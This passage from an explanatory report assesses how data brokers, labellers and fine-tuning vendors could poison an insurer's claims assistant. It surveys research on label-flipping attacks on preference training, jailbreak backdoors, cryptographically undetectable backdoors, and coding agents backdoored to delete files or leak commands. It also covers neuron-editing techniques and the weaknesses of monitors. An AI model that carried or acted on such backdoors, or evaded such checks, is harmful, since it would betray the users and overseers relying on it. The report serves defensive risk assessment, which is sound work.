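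This helps buyers because they can reject a delivery without finding each bad item in it. But Hu and colleagues tested the method only on data built to contain a hidden trait, and their main experiments did not include the *Phantom Transfer* datasets. The recovered text can contain invented details, and a single instruction may capture only the strongest influence on a dataset. They also found that some datasets that had no effect under the usual training recipe passed on the trait when the recipe changed, so an insurer that tests a dataset with one vendor and then moves to another would need to test it again.

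### Whether a broker has sold poisoned data

None of these studies examined brokers' private products or documented a broker knowingly selling poisoned data. The poisoned traces and synthetic datasets all came from the researchers themselves. Carlini and colleagues did look for real cases of the domain-buying attack in two public image datasets, by searching for web domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images. In one dataset they found a single such domain, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. In the other, LAION-400M, they found nothing malicious, though they inspected only a sample of the domains with altered images.

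That search relied on public lists of addresses and older copies of the data, which outsiders can't get for a private dataset. If the insurer found forty examples in its file that favoured one garage, it would still need the original claim files and a copy of the dataset from each stage of the chain to show who added them and that they did so on purpose.

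## Contract labellers

Contract labellers supply the other half of the insurer's 40,000 fine-tuning examples and make the comparisons for preference training. A saboteur has more control when writing examples, because they choose every word that the model will imitate. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that 50 to 90 malicious examples may be enough to poison the model. A labeller comparing two drafts can only pick one of them, and there are more training steps between that choice and the assistant's behaviour.

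### How a comparison becomes behaviour

Suppose a labeller sees two draft assessments of a repair invoice. Draft *a* recommends an inspection because the price looks high, and draft *b* recommends paying at once. The labeller marks *a* as better.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the vendor uses thousands of these records to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. The reward model then scores the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has no separate reward model. It adjusts the assistant directly, and an answer's score is a measure of how much more readily the assistant writes it than before. Both methods normally use the same formula for the chance that a labeller prefers *a* to *b*:

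$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the two scores, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1.4 gives about 80%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. If the current probability of *a* is $p$, a label for *a* pushes the score gap between *a* and *b* up by $1-p$, and a label for *b* pushes it down by $p$. At 80%, an honest label for *a* pushes the gap up by 0.2 and a reversed one pushes it down by 0.8, so one reversed label cancels four honest ones. Reversing a label changes the push by $(1-p)+p=1$ for any $p$. Researchers have since used this constant both to attack preference training and to defend it.

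### Sixty labels in fifty thousand

The pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the share of labels that favour *a*, so the effect of reversed labels depends on where they are.

Suppose the insurer collects 50,000 comparisons, and 100 of them are about invoices from the garage in the earlier example. The owner's friend handles most claims from that region and reverses 60 of the 100.

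60 ÷ 50,000 = 0.12% of the dataset

60 ÷ 100 = 60% of the comparisons about the garage

If honest labellers would always have chosen the inspection, and the model learned about this garage separately from everything else, the probability of preferring the inspection would settle at 40%. The inspection would then score about 0.4 lower than paying at once, since $\log(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.4$, so training would favour paying at once. If the same 60 reversals were spread evenly over all subjects, the probability of preferring the honest answer would be 99.88%.

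The friend needs to reverse fewer labels when honest labellers disagree. If they prefer the inspection in only 80 of the 100 comparisons, reversing 31 of those 80 is enough to put it in the minority, by 49 to 51.

A real model doesn't learn about each garage separately, so comparisons about other garages would also affect its judgement of this one and pull it back towards an inspection. The calculation shows that a tiny percentage of all labels can be a majority of those on one subject, but it doesn't prove that 60 labels would change a language model's behaviour.

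### A backdoor made from comparisons

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested a more ambitious attack on real language models, in which a labeller tries to plant a trigger that makes a chatbot comply with any harmful request. They used a public dataset from Anthropic for which each labeller wrote prompts and chose the better of two answers to each. A malicious labeller could therefore add the trigger to harmful prompts and mark the more harmful answer as better. They simulated this by altering part of a set of about 42,500 comparisons, then trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on it.

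Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, it scored the safer answer higher in only 44% of test cases, down from 75%. Without the trigger, its accuracy barely changed even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the poisoning.

The finished chatbot was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were poisoned, and the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. Rando and Tramèr offer two reasons why the chatbot was harder to corrupt. The attacker doesn't control the answers that the chatbot writes during reinforcement learning, because the reward model scores those. Honest labellers also disagree so often that the method has to tolerate a lot of noise. Poisoning 3% of the comparisons was enough when the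 researchers ran the reinforcement learning for two passes instead of one. It was also enough when the attacker concentrated on one harmful subject, although the backdoor then worked poorly on others.

The two-pass result suggests that poisoning works differently for comparisons than for written examples. Two passes at 3% expose the chatbot to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, yet the resulting backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoned share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. They didn't vary the size of the dataset, so their evidence is weaker than that from the fine-tuning experiments in which the outcome depended on the absolute number.

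They assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the vendor reused the labellers' prompts for reinforcement learning. They also thought that poisoning 5% of the labels might be impractical for an attacker, but that depends on the size of the workforce. In a team of twenty who share the work equally, each person supplies 5% of the labels, and a specialised project for an insurer could easily have a team that small.

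### Choosing which labels to reverse

Many labellers never write prompts and can only choose between the answers they receive. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few choices an attacker in this position would need to reverse. They assumed the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset, which fits an insider at the labelling firm or the vendor better than an ordinary labeller.

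The method relies on redundancy in the labels. A reward model describes each answer by a fixed number of features, between 3,072 and 5,120 in the models used. When a dataset has many more comparisons than features, different sets of labels can produce the same scores. The attacker can start from a crude attack that works and search for a set of labels that has nearly the same effect but reverses fewer of the original labels.

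The team started with an existing attack that reversed 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. They compared it with the reduced version by training three real language models with DPO.

| Comparisons in the dataset | Model | Reversals saved | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase in answer length, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73,907 | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
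| 73,907 | Llama-2 7B | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| 73,907 | Llama-2 13B | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| 160,800 | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| 160,800 | Llama-2 7B | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| 160,800 | Llama-2 13B | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

At most, the method reduces the number of reversed labels from about 8,000 to 5,600, or 3.5% of the dataset, but this also halves the effect. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 comparisons, it didn't reduce the number at all because there were fewer training comparisons than features. This refinement therefore poses little threat to a buyer with a few thousand comparisons, though the crude attack remains possible. The attack's goal of longer answers is also fairly harmless, and these results don't show what it would take to make an assistant favour one garage.

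In May 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied DPO on a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance. They used a simplified model whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. In such a model, reversing a given label shifts the training signal by the same amount and in the same direction throughout training, which follows from the constant in the sigmoid formula. An attacker can therefore work out before training which reversals would add up to a desired change. Each shift has a limited size, so there is also a minimum number of reversals:

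$$\text{reversals needed} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

Here $\lVert g \rVert$ measures how strongly the honest data would pull the model away from the attacker's goal, and $\beta$ is a training setting that scales the effect of each comparison. The paper also gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can reach its target. An attack is harder when each label has a small effect and different labels push in different directions.

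The tests involved 7 reversals among 50 comparisons and 10 among 401, all from a public dataset called Stanford Human Preferences. The researchers first picked the labels and calculated the change that reversing them would cause, which guaranteed that a solution existed. They then checked whether their search methods could find the same labels. On the smaller set, both methods found all seven in under a second. This shows that the search works when a solution exists, but not that seven reversals would achieve a goal that an attacker had chosen freely. The tests did not include a full language model.

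An attacker who can add comparisons has more freedom. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses mathematically how many invented comparisons it takes to teach a model a chosen behaviour. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number grows in proportion to the size of the existing dataset. In that setting, buying more honest comparisons would make the attack harder, unlike with an ordinary backdoor in fine-tuning data.

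### Training methods that resist reversed labels

The fixed shift also helps defenders, because its size is the same whichever answer the labeller chose. A vendor can therefore calculate how much damage each label could do without knowing whether the labeller was honest. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai proposed ranking all comparisons by this potential damage and removing the highest-ranked ones before training. The number removed is the vendor's guess at the most labels an attacker might have reversed. A second version adds a penalty for moving the model far from its starting point.

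The main test used 160,000 comparisons and reversed 30% of the labels. The researchers describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table shows how far the trained model's preferences were from those of a model trained normally on clean data, so lower numbers are better.

| Training method | Random reversals | Reversals of the highest-impact labels | Reversals aimed at a chosen behaviour |
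|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Removal of high-impact comparisons | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Removal and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The bottom row shows an earlier method that corrects for labellers' random mistakes. It worked best against random errors and worst against the targeted attack, where it was almost four times as far off as ordinary training, because it assumes that errors are spread evenly across the data and a saboteur's errors are not.

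Removing comparisons helped greatly when the attacker had reversed exactly the labels that the defence removed. Against the targeted attack, the defence removed only 42% of the reversed labels, and losing honest comparisons made the result slightly worse than with no defence. Adding the penalty lowered the figure to 0.118, but most of that improvement came from the penalty alone.

These defences can also do more harm than a small attack. In another test, on 6,000 comparisons from the same dataset, the team reversed 5% of the labels. Ordinary training produced a model 0.015 away from the clean one, compared with 0.030 for training with both removal and the penalty. A saboteur among the insurer's labellers is far more likely to control 5% of the data than 30%, so the vendor would have little reason to use this defence routinely. In most of the experiments, the team trained a simple model on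 fixed numerical summaries of text. They also tried a small neural network as a preliminary extension, but nobody has yet shown that the method protects a complete language model.

Another approach estimates how likely each comparison's label is to be wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *When Human Preferences Flip* because they consider flipped preferences "ubiquitous" in human feedback. A vendor looking for sabotage therefore has to find it among many honest mistakes.

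### Quality controls

To find bad work, labelling firms mix in test questions with known answers, give the same item to more than one person, measure how often labellers agree, and keep a record for each worker. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings on one platform, Figure Eight, where three people labelled each item, one question in ten was a test, and workers had to get at least 70% of the tests right. Someone who clicks at random on yes-or-no questions gets about half right and soon fails.

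The garage owner's friend passes the tests easily, because the friend answers honestly on every subject but one. Suppose the friend makes 5,000 comparisons, 0.2% of them about the garage, and answers 250 test questions drawn from the same mix of subjects. On average, 0.5 test questions would be about the garage, and getting one wrong would lower an otherwise perfect score only to 99.6%.

Agreement scores have the same weakness. If the friend normally agrees with colleagues on 80% of comparisons, reversing 60 choices lowers the figure to about 79.3%, and honest labellers' scores can easily differ by more than that.

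Workers can also cooperate to beat the tests. Good test questions are expensive to write, so firms reuse a small number, and workers can learn to recognise them by sharing what they have seen. Checco and colleagues ran simulations based on the logs of real jobs and assumed that all the workers took part. Workers who answered carefully only when they suspected a test still stayed above the 70% pass mark on average. The researchers expected workers to save almost no time if only a tenth of them cooperated, and a larger set of test questions made recognition much harder.

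Some systems give more weight to answers from workers with reliable records. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared eight ways to combine several people's answers to yes-or-no questions. In one dataset, three people judged whether each pair of product descriptions matched. In the other, twenty people judged whether each tweet was positive. The researchers added simulated saboteurs who either answered every question wrongly or answered honestly except on chosen items.

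Two methods that estimate each worker's rate of different kinds of error resisted indiscriminate sabotage well but were the most vulnerable to targeted sabotage. The saboteurs' honest answers earned them a good reputation, which gave their false answers more weight. As the number of saboteurs rose, accuracy on the targeted items fell, but overall accuracy generally rose because the saboteurs did most of their work well. A manager who watched only the overall figure would have concluded that quality was improving. A neural-network method and datasets with more answers per item held up better. However, the study used simple factual questions and trained no language model on the results.

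Breaking the records down by subject would expose the friend. Someone who agrees with colleagues on 80% of all comparisons but only 20% of those about one garage stands out, if the firm has kept the worker's identity with each label and the buyer has the right to audit the firm. But if twenty accounts reversed three labels each, no single account's record would look unusual. The insurer's own claims handlers could still find the problem by relabelling a sample of comparisons from each subject where a wrong decision would be expensive, but only if the sample included the garage.

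### Three labellers and a group of colluders

Giving each item to three people and taking the majority answer protects well against one saboteur. How well it protects against a group depends on the share of accounts that the group controls. Call that share $s$, and suppose the platform picks three accounts at random from a large pool. The group has exactly two of the three with probability $3s^2(1-s)$ and all three with probability $s^3$, so its chance of a majority is

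$$3s^2(1-s) + s^3$$

At $s$ = 10%, this is 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%. At $s$ = 30%, it is 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6%. The same reasoning gives the figures for five labellers.

| Share of accounts controlled | One labeller per item | Three labellers | Five labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A group would need about 57% of all accounts to decide 60 of the 100 comparisons about the garage. Assigning each comparison to three random people is therefore a strong defence against a small group, and stronger than any defence in the 2023 experiment, where one person decided each comparison.

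The formula counts only the items on which the group has a majority by itself, but the group can also win the vote when an honest labeller makes a mistake. If each honest labeller chooses the worse answer 20% of the time, three honest labellers get the majority vote wrong on 10.4% of items. When a group controls 10% of the accounts and always chooses the worse answer on its target, the figure rises to 19.1%. That is an increase of almost nine percentage points, compared with the 2.8 given by the formula.

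Assignment is also often less random than the formula assumes. A group with 30 accounts out of 1,000 would win a majority on about 0.3% of items. But if the insurer needs people who can read Portuguese repair invoices, and only 60 accounts qualify, the same 30 accounts would make up half the pool, and the group could expect to decide half the items. Platforms that let workers choose their own tasks have a similar problem.

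### Who is behind an account

The calculation counts accounts, but several accounts can belong to one person. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on labelling platforms. Most of the offers involved Outlier, a platform owned by the data-labelling company Scale AI. Outlier pays different rates in different countries, so a worker in Kenya or India can earn more through an account registered in Europe or North America. Some workers buy such an account, while others work through one and split the pay with its owner.

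One man told the reporters he set up ten false accounts a day, and another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his. A worker in Kenya said he gave half his earnings to an account owner in Canada. The reporters couldn't verify most of these claims, and some came from people who were trying to sell them something. When the reporters tried to buy an account, they were scammed. They paid $70 and then another $30, refused when the seller demanded $50 more, and never received an account.

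AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier did not answer directly. It said that "every contributor must pass identity verification before accessing work" and that it used behavioural signals and fraud detection to find suspicious accounts, which it investigated and closed where necessary. Workers in Europe told the reporters that the company had become stricter.

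This is evidence of fraud over identity and pay. The workers in the investigation wanted to be paid and to avoid suspension for poor work, and none of them offered to alter labels for a customer's rival. But the trade weakens the controls buyers rely on. An identity check at sign-up is weak evidence of who is using the account a month later. A worker's record may combine the work of several people, and one person with three accounts may appear to be three independent labellers.

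### Spam at Scale AI and the breach at Mercor

In June 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported, citing internal documents, that unqualified contributors had submitted large amounts of spam to a Scale AI project for Google in 2023 and 2024. Scale disputed the report and said it removed spam before delivering data to customers. The reported problem was poor work, some of it probably dishonest, by people who wanted to be paid for little effort. Nothing in the report suggested that they were trying to teach Google's models a particular behaviour.

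Mercor recruits specialists to write and grade training data for AI developers. In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into releases of LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets software use models from many different companies. Mercor confirmed that the compromise had affected it, and hackers claimed to have stolen its data. Public accounts of the breach describe stolen data but do not report that anyone altered a label. However, an intruder who can copy a labelling firm's files may also be able to change them, and the attack that Kusaka and colleagues designed requires the kind of full dataset that such a firm holds.

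## Fine-tuning vendors and the models they start from

A fine-tuning vendor decides how to use the examples that data brokers and labellers supply. It also handles things those suppliers don't, including its copy of the base model and the file it delivers. A dishonest vendor, or an intruder in its systems, can therefore plant a backdoor even if all 40,000 of the insurer's examples are clean.

### What the vendor controls

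The vendor chooses the base model and often downloads it from a public repository. The insurer may know the model's name but not whether the vendor's copy matches the original developer's. The vendor then mixes the training data and may add general examples of its own, for instance to stop the model from losing other skills. The insurer doesn't normally see the final mixture. If the vendor added 100 poisoned examples to the insurer's 40,000, they would make up about 0.25% of the total.

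The training code reads the examples, orders them and draws the random numbers for training. It could also change some examples after the insurer has checked them. In RLHF, the vendor also builds the reward model, so the vendor can change which answers score well without altering any preference comparison. After training, the vendor saves the weights or adapter to a file, and anyone with write access to that file can change it.

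### Three ways to buy fine-tuning

What the insurer buys determines how much of this it can check. The vendor may train the model and either host it on its own servers or deliver the weights. Or the insurer may upload its data to a vendor's platform and start the training itself.

| Arrangement | Base model | Data and training code | Finished weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor trains and hosts | The buyer knows the name the vendor gives | The buyer knows which examples it supplied, but sees neither the final mixture nor the code | The buyer can't see them, and the vendor can replace them at any time |
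| Vendor trains and delivers weights | The buyer can compare the delivered file with the original, if the original is public | As above | The buyer has a fixed file that it can inspect, store and train further |
| Business trains on the vendor's platform | The buyer chooses from the vendor's list | The buyer chooses the data and some settings, but can't see what the platform does with them | The buyer can inspect them only if the platform allows downloads |

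With a hosted model, the insurer can only send claims and read the answers. An acceptance test the assistant passes in March may not apply in April, because the vendor could be running a different model by then. If the vendor delivers the weights, the insurer can avoid this problem by storing the file it tested and recording its hash.

The platform arrangement gives the buyer the most control over the data, which can create a false sense of security. The insurer knows what it uploaded but has to trust the platform to train on that data unchanged.

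### From BadNets to undetectable backdoors

The problem predates today's language models. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied outsourced training of image classifiers, which could take weeks to train on many processors. Many users therefore paid a cloud service to train them or adapted a ready-made model. The researchers built classifiers for handwritten digits and US street signs that did well on the user's own validation examples but misclassified inputs containing a trigger chosen by the attacker. The standard acceptance test, measuring accuracy on examples held back from training, could not reveal the backdoor because none of those examples contained the trigger.

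*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some models, better tests could not always find a backdoor, under standard assumptions in cryptography. In the paper's example, a bank pays a vendor to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The vendor then secretly sells applicants instructions for making a tiny change to their application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank's model approves it.

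Their definition compares an honestly trained classifier $h$ with a backdoored one $\tilde h$. The vendor keeps a secret key $k$, and for any input $x$ it can use the key to produce a very similar input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

$$x' = \text{Activate}(x;\,k), \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The two possible answers are 1 and −1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$ noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

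Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results. One applies to any classifier and covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs, like the buyer of a hosted model. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks whether fine details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the vendor wants, and otherwise it answers as the original model would. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, and this is thought to be impossible in a realistic amount of time. Even a tester who has seen some inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make a new one.

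The other result holds even if the tester has the complete model and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model. One kind uses random Fourier features, which pass the input through randomly chosen waves before a classifier is fitted. The other consists of certain networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The vendor runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. The proofs assume that two mathematical problems, one related to lattices and the other to finding hidden patterns in noisy data, have no efficient solution.

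### What the theorem means for language models

Neither result shows that a language model can carry a backdoor that nobody could find by inspecting its weights. The proofs that a backdoor can escape such inspection depend on a random layer, but developers train all the layers of a language model. The result for any classifier doesn't cover a buyer who can open the file and might see the signature check. The proofs also don't establish how common such backdoors are, or that a backdoor created with poisoned examples would be undetectable.

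They are still relevant to the insurer's hosted assistant, which in the end recommends whether to pay a claim. If the vendor is willing to build in such a check, no number of test claims will rule it out. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that such backdoors can survive further training.

An attacker who can only supply poisoned examples has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that such an attacker can't plant a trigger rule that is easy for a model to learn but impossible for a defender to work out. If training on labelled examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with the model's weights and an equally large set of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn that way, the attacker's model won't learn it either.

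Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the secret rule improved together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This limits what a labeller or data broker can do, since they influence the model only through examples. A vendor also controls the random numbers and the weights, which Kaneko's proof excludes. The defender also needs a representative set of triggers to learn from, which an insurer that doesn't suspect a backdoor wouldn't have. The proof concerns reconstructing the trigger rule and doesn't provide a way to detect a backdoor.

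### A platform that reverses the customer's labels

In the platform arrangement, a vendor can poison data that was clean when the customer uploaded it. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, simulated a preference-training tool that does this. A classifier in the tool finds the customer's comparisons on a topic the attacker targets, and the tool swaps the better and worse answers in some or all of them before training the reward model. The customer's own copy of the data doesn't change, so checking it again wouldn't reveal the swaps.

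In the experiment, the customer wanted to make a language model less hateful, and the tool reversed comparisons involving hate speech. The table shows how accurately the resulting reward models picked the better answer.

| Share of on-topic comparisons reversed | DistilBERT | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
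| 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Even when the tool reversed every comparison on the topic, accuracy fell by only three to seven percentage points. A real customer would see only one accuracy figure and have no clean model to compare it with. Entezami and Naseh report that language models trained with the poisoned reward models moved towards the behaviour the customer had wanted to remove. However, they used small, old models and built the poisoning tool themselves. They don't accuse any existing platform of doing this.

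For a narrower topic, the fall in accuracy would be far too small to notice. In the earlier example, 100 of the insurer's 50,000 comparisons were about one garage. If the reward model's accuracy on that garage fell from 75% to zero, and a test set had the same mix of subjects, overall accuracy would fall by 0.15 percentage points (0.002 × 75).

### A base model that already has a backdoor

An honest vendor may still start from a poisoned model. Boisvert and colleagues, whose work on poisoned agent traces appears above, also tested whether a customer's clean data would remove an existing backdoor. They trained models to leak user data when a trigger appeared, then fine-tuned them again on clean examples.

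For the agents that call software tools, the clean data came in sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. Only 70 examples in each set came from the airline tasks used in the test, and the rest were general examples of tool use. The attack success rate stayed above 90%. For the agents that operate websites, the researchers used a clean version of the same dataset they had poisoned, which gave the buyer an unusually good chance, but the rate stayed at 100%. The models also improved at their proper tasks at first, so the insurer would have seen the fine-tuning work as intended.

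The starting models had very strong backdoors. The researchers used poison rates of 50% for the tool agents and 25% for the web agents, although 2.5% was enough to plant a backdoor in their other tool-use experiment. A weaker backdoor might fade sooner, but someone who publishes a poisoned base model can choose as high a poison rate as they like.

The team then tried a monitor called Watch the Weights, which compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and identifies the main directions in which they changed. It records how strongly normal tasks activate those directions and flags any later task that falls outside the usual range. The monitor caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tool tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. Because it flagged every web task, its alerts there could not help a buyer tell attacks from normal use. At the tool-task rate, an insurer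 with 1,000 harmless claims a day would have to review 970 of them.

Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the examples used to set the normal range. In the tool tests, most of these examples showed general tool use, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. Better-matched examples might reduce the false alarms, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

### Coding agents

Coding agents write and run programs on a user's computer, so a backdoor in one can do immediate damage. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security post, warned on 12 November 2026 that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) could make such agents run an attacker's code. Three of the people who wrote the post also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a research paper from Northeastern University and Microsoft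 that month, which measures how well an attack of this kind works.

The attacker in that study controls the whole fine-tuning process but has no influence on the model after publishing it. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to carry out one of three harmful actions when triggered: deleting the user's files, leaking the user's commands or opening the computer to remote control. They tested the models on tasks like those used in training and on five well-known software projects not used in training.

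For every 100 clean traces, the researchers added up to 50 poisoned ones. With 10 or fewer, the attack never worked on the unfamiliar projects. With 25, its average success rate on those projects ranged from 33% to 63%, depending on the model and the harmful action, and with 50 it ranged from 84% to 95%. On familiar tasks, 25 poisoned traces were enough for a success rate of at least 86%. The highest ratio meant about 1,200 poisoned traces, a quarter of the final mixture after the researchers added more clean examples.

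This is much more poison than the 100 traces that worked in the simulated shop, probably in part because the shop's test tasks closely resembled its training tasks. Some earlier experiments may therefore make attacks look easier than they would be in a buyer's own setting. Few labellers could supply a quarter of the training data, but a vendor could easily add that much.

The poisoned fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary programming, which might have deterred buyers, so the researchers briefly trained the models on clean tasks with reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores on two programming benchmarks, including tasks on which the model ran out of time, and the success rate for the attack that leaks commands.

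| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| After poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion parameters, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| After poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

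The smaller model outperformed the original on one benchmark and did slightly worse on the other. The larger model's scores barely recovered, mainly because its runs often timed out. Without the timed-out runs, it beat the original on the first benchmark and came within about one percentage point on the second. The backdoor survived in both models.

Syros and colleagues also made a version of the backdoor that activated only in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. With the trigger present there, the larger model carried out the harmful action in 95% of tests and the smaller one in 63%. Neither did so in Pi, an open-source alternative. A buyer who tests a model in one program and uses it in another could therefore miss the backdoor. In the main experiments, the models' written reasoning acknowledged the trigger, so someone reading the logs could have noticed it. But Syros and colleagues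 cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to hide such signs.

In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) give an example closer to the insurer's triage of claims, although their evidence is weaker. They fine-tuned two models to sort security alerts, using a dataset that included mislabelled alerts about one user. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert about that user while scoring 82.7% overall, up from about 18% before fine-tuning. But 85% of the ordinary alerts in the dataset were harmless, so a model that called everything harmless would have scored about as well. One of the models missed 71% of the user's malicious alerts even when trained on clean data. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models learned a targeted backdoor or a general tendency to dismiss alerts.

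### Adapters and downloaded model files

If the vendor delivers only an adapter instead of a full set of weights, the buyer can get the base model directly from its developer, and all of the vendor's changes are in one small file. If the vendor merges the adapter into the base model first, the buyer needs the original weights to see what changed.

The adapter itself can still contain a backdoor, and Syros and colleagues used adapters to plant theirs. On public repositories, people also merge adapters and upload the results under new names, so users may not know who made the parts. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites research showing that backdoored adapters can spread through these merges and re-uploads, much as poisoned examples can pass from one data broker to another.

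Many more people could plant a backdoor in a downloaded model than could build the model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security firm AISLE describes planting the same backdoor in five open models with one small fine-tune each. Every model it checked behaved as intended. The firm also notes that a trigger can be a general concept instead of a fixed phrase. Such a trigger is harder to train, but it leaves no particular string to search for.

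Model files can also contain ordinary malware. Some older file formats allow code to run as soon as a user loads the model, and security researchers have found malicious files of this type on public repositories. This has happened outside the laboratory, unlike most of the attacks in this section. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this threat from a backdoor that the model has learned. Safer file formats and malware scanners address code that runs on loading, but they can't show how the model will behave.

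Public models sometimes come with their own code, which a vendor may run during fine-tuning without reading it closely. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes how such code could find secrets in the customer's training data and make the model memorise them so that an attacker can extract them later. This is data theft rather than poisoning, but it shows that buyers who train on their own computers still need to check outside code.

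An attacker with access to a finished model may be able to plant a backdoor without training the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports a technique called Lazarus, which does this by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. The researchers chose neurons that rarely activate, so the model otherwise behaved normally. This isn't strictly data poisoning, because the attacker changes the weights directly, but the buyer gets the same kind of backdoor.

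*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a stolen account or a compromised storage system could give an attacker the access needed to plant the backdoor, even at an honest vendor. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Its researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits, but that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. A buyer who has both the original and the fine-tuned weights can look for large changes concentrated in a few places, since ordinary fine-tuning changes weights more broadly, but the buyer of a hosted model has neither set. A backdoor created by fine-tuning on poisoned examples would probably not stand out this way.

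### Whether a buyer can verify the training

Suppose the insurer and the vendor agree on a base model, a fixed set of examples and the training settings. The insurer wants evidence that the vendor used these and nothing else.

The insurer could hire another firm to repeat the training. This takes about as much computing as the original run, which can be affordable for a small model. Syros and colleagues ran each model's poisoned fine-tuning on a single Nvidia A100 processor, although the reinforcement learning needed four. To get identical weights, the other firm would need the same random numbers, order of examples and software, and often the same type of processor, because tiny rounding differences build up during training. If the weights don't match exactly, the insurer can only compare how the two models behave, and even honest runs produce models that behave differently. In the *SilentCall*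 experiments, changing only the random seed could greatly alter how often the backdoor worked.

Retraining also reproduces any poison in the agreed data or the base model, so it is most useful against a vendor that adds something of its own. The insurer could even use the second firm's model instead, which would avoid anything the original vendor had secretly added.

Training logs take less work to provide because the vendor normally keeps them anyway. They record the settings, the training error and the progress of the run, but a dishonest vendor could supply the log of a clean run alongside a model from a different run. Even a genuine log may be of little use, since the training error in those *SilentCall* runs did not reveal the difference.

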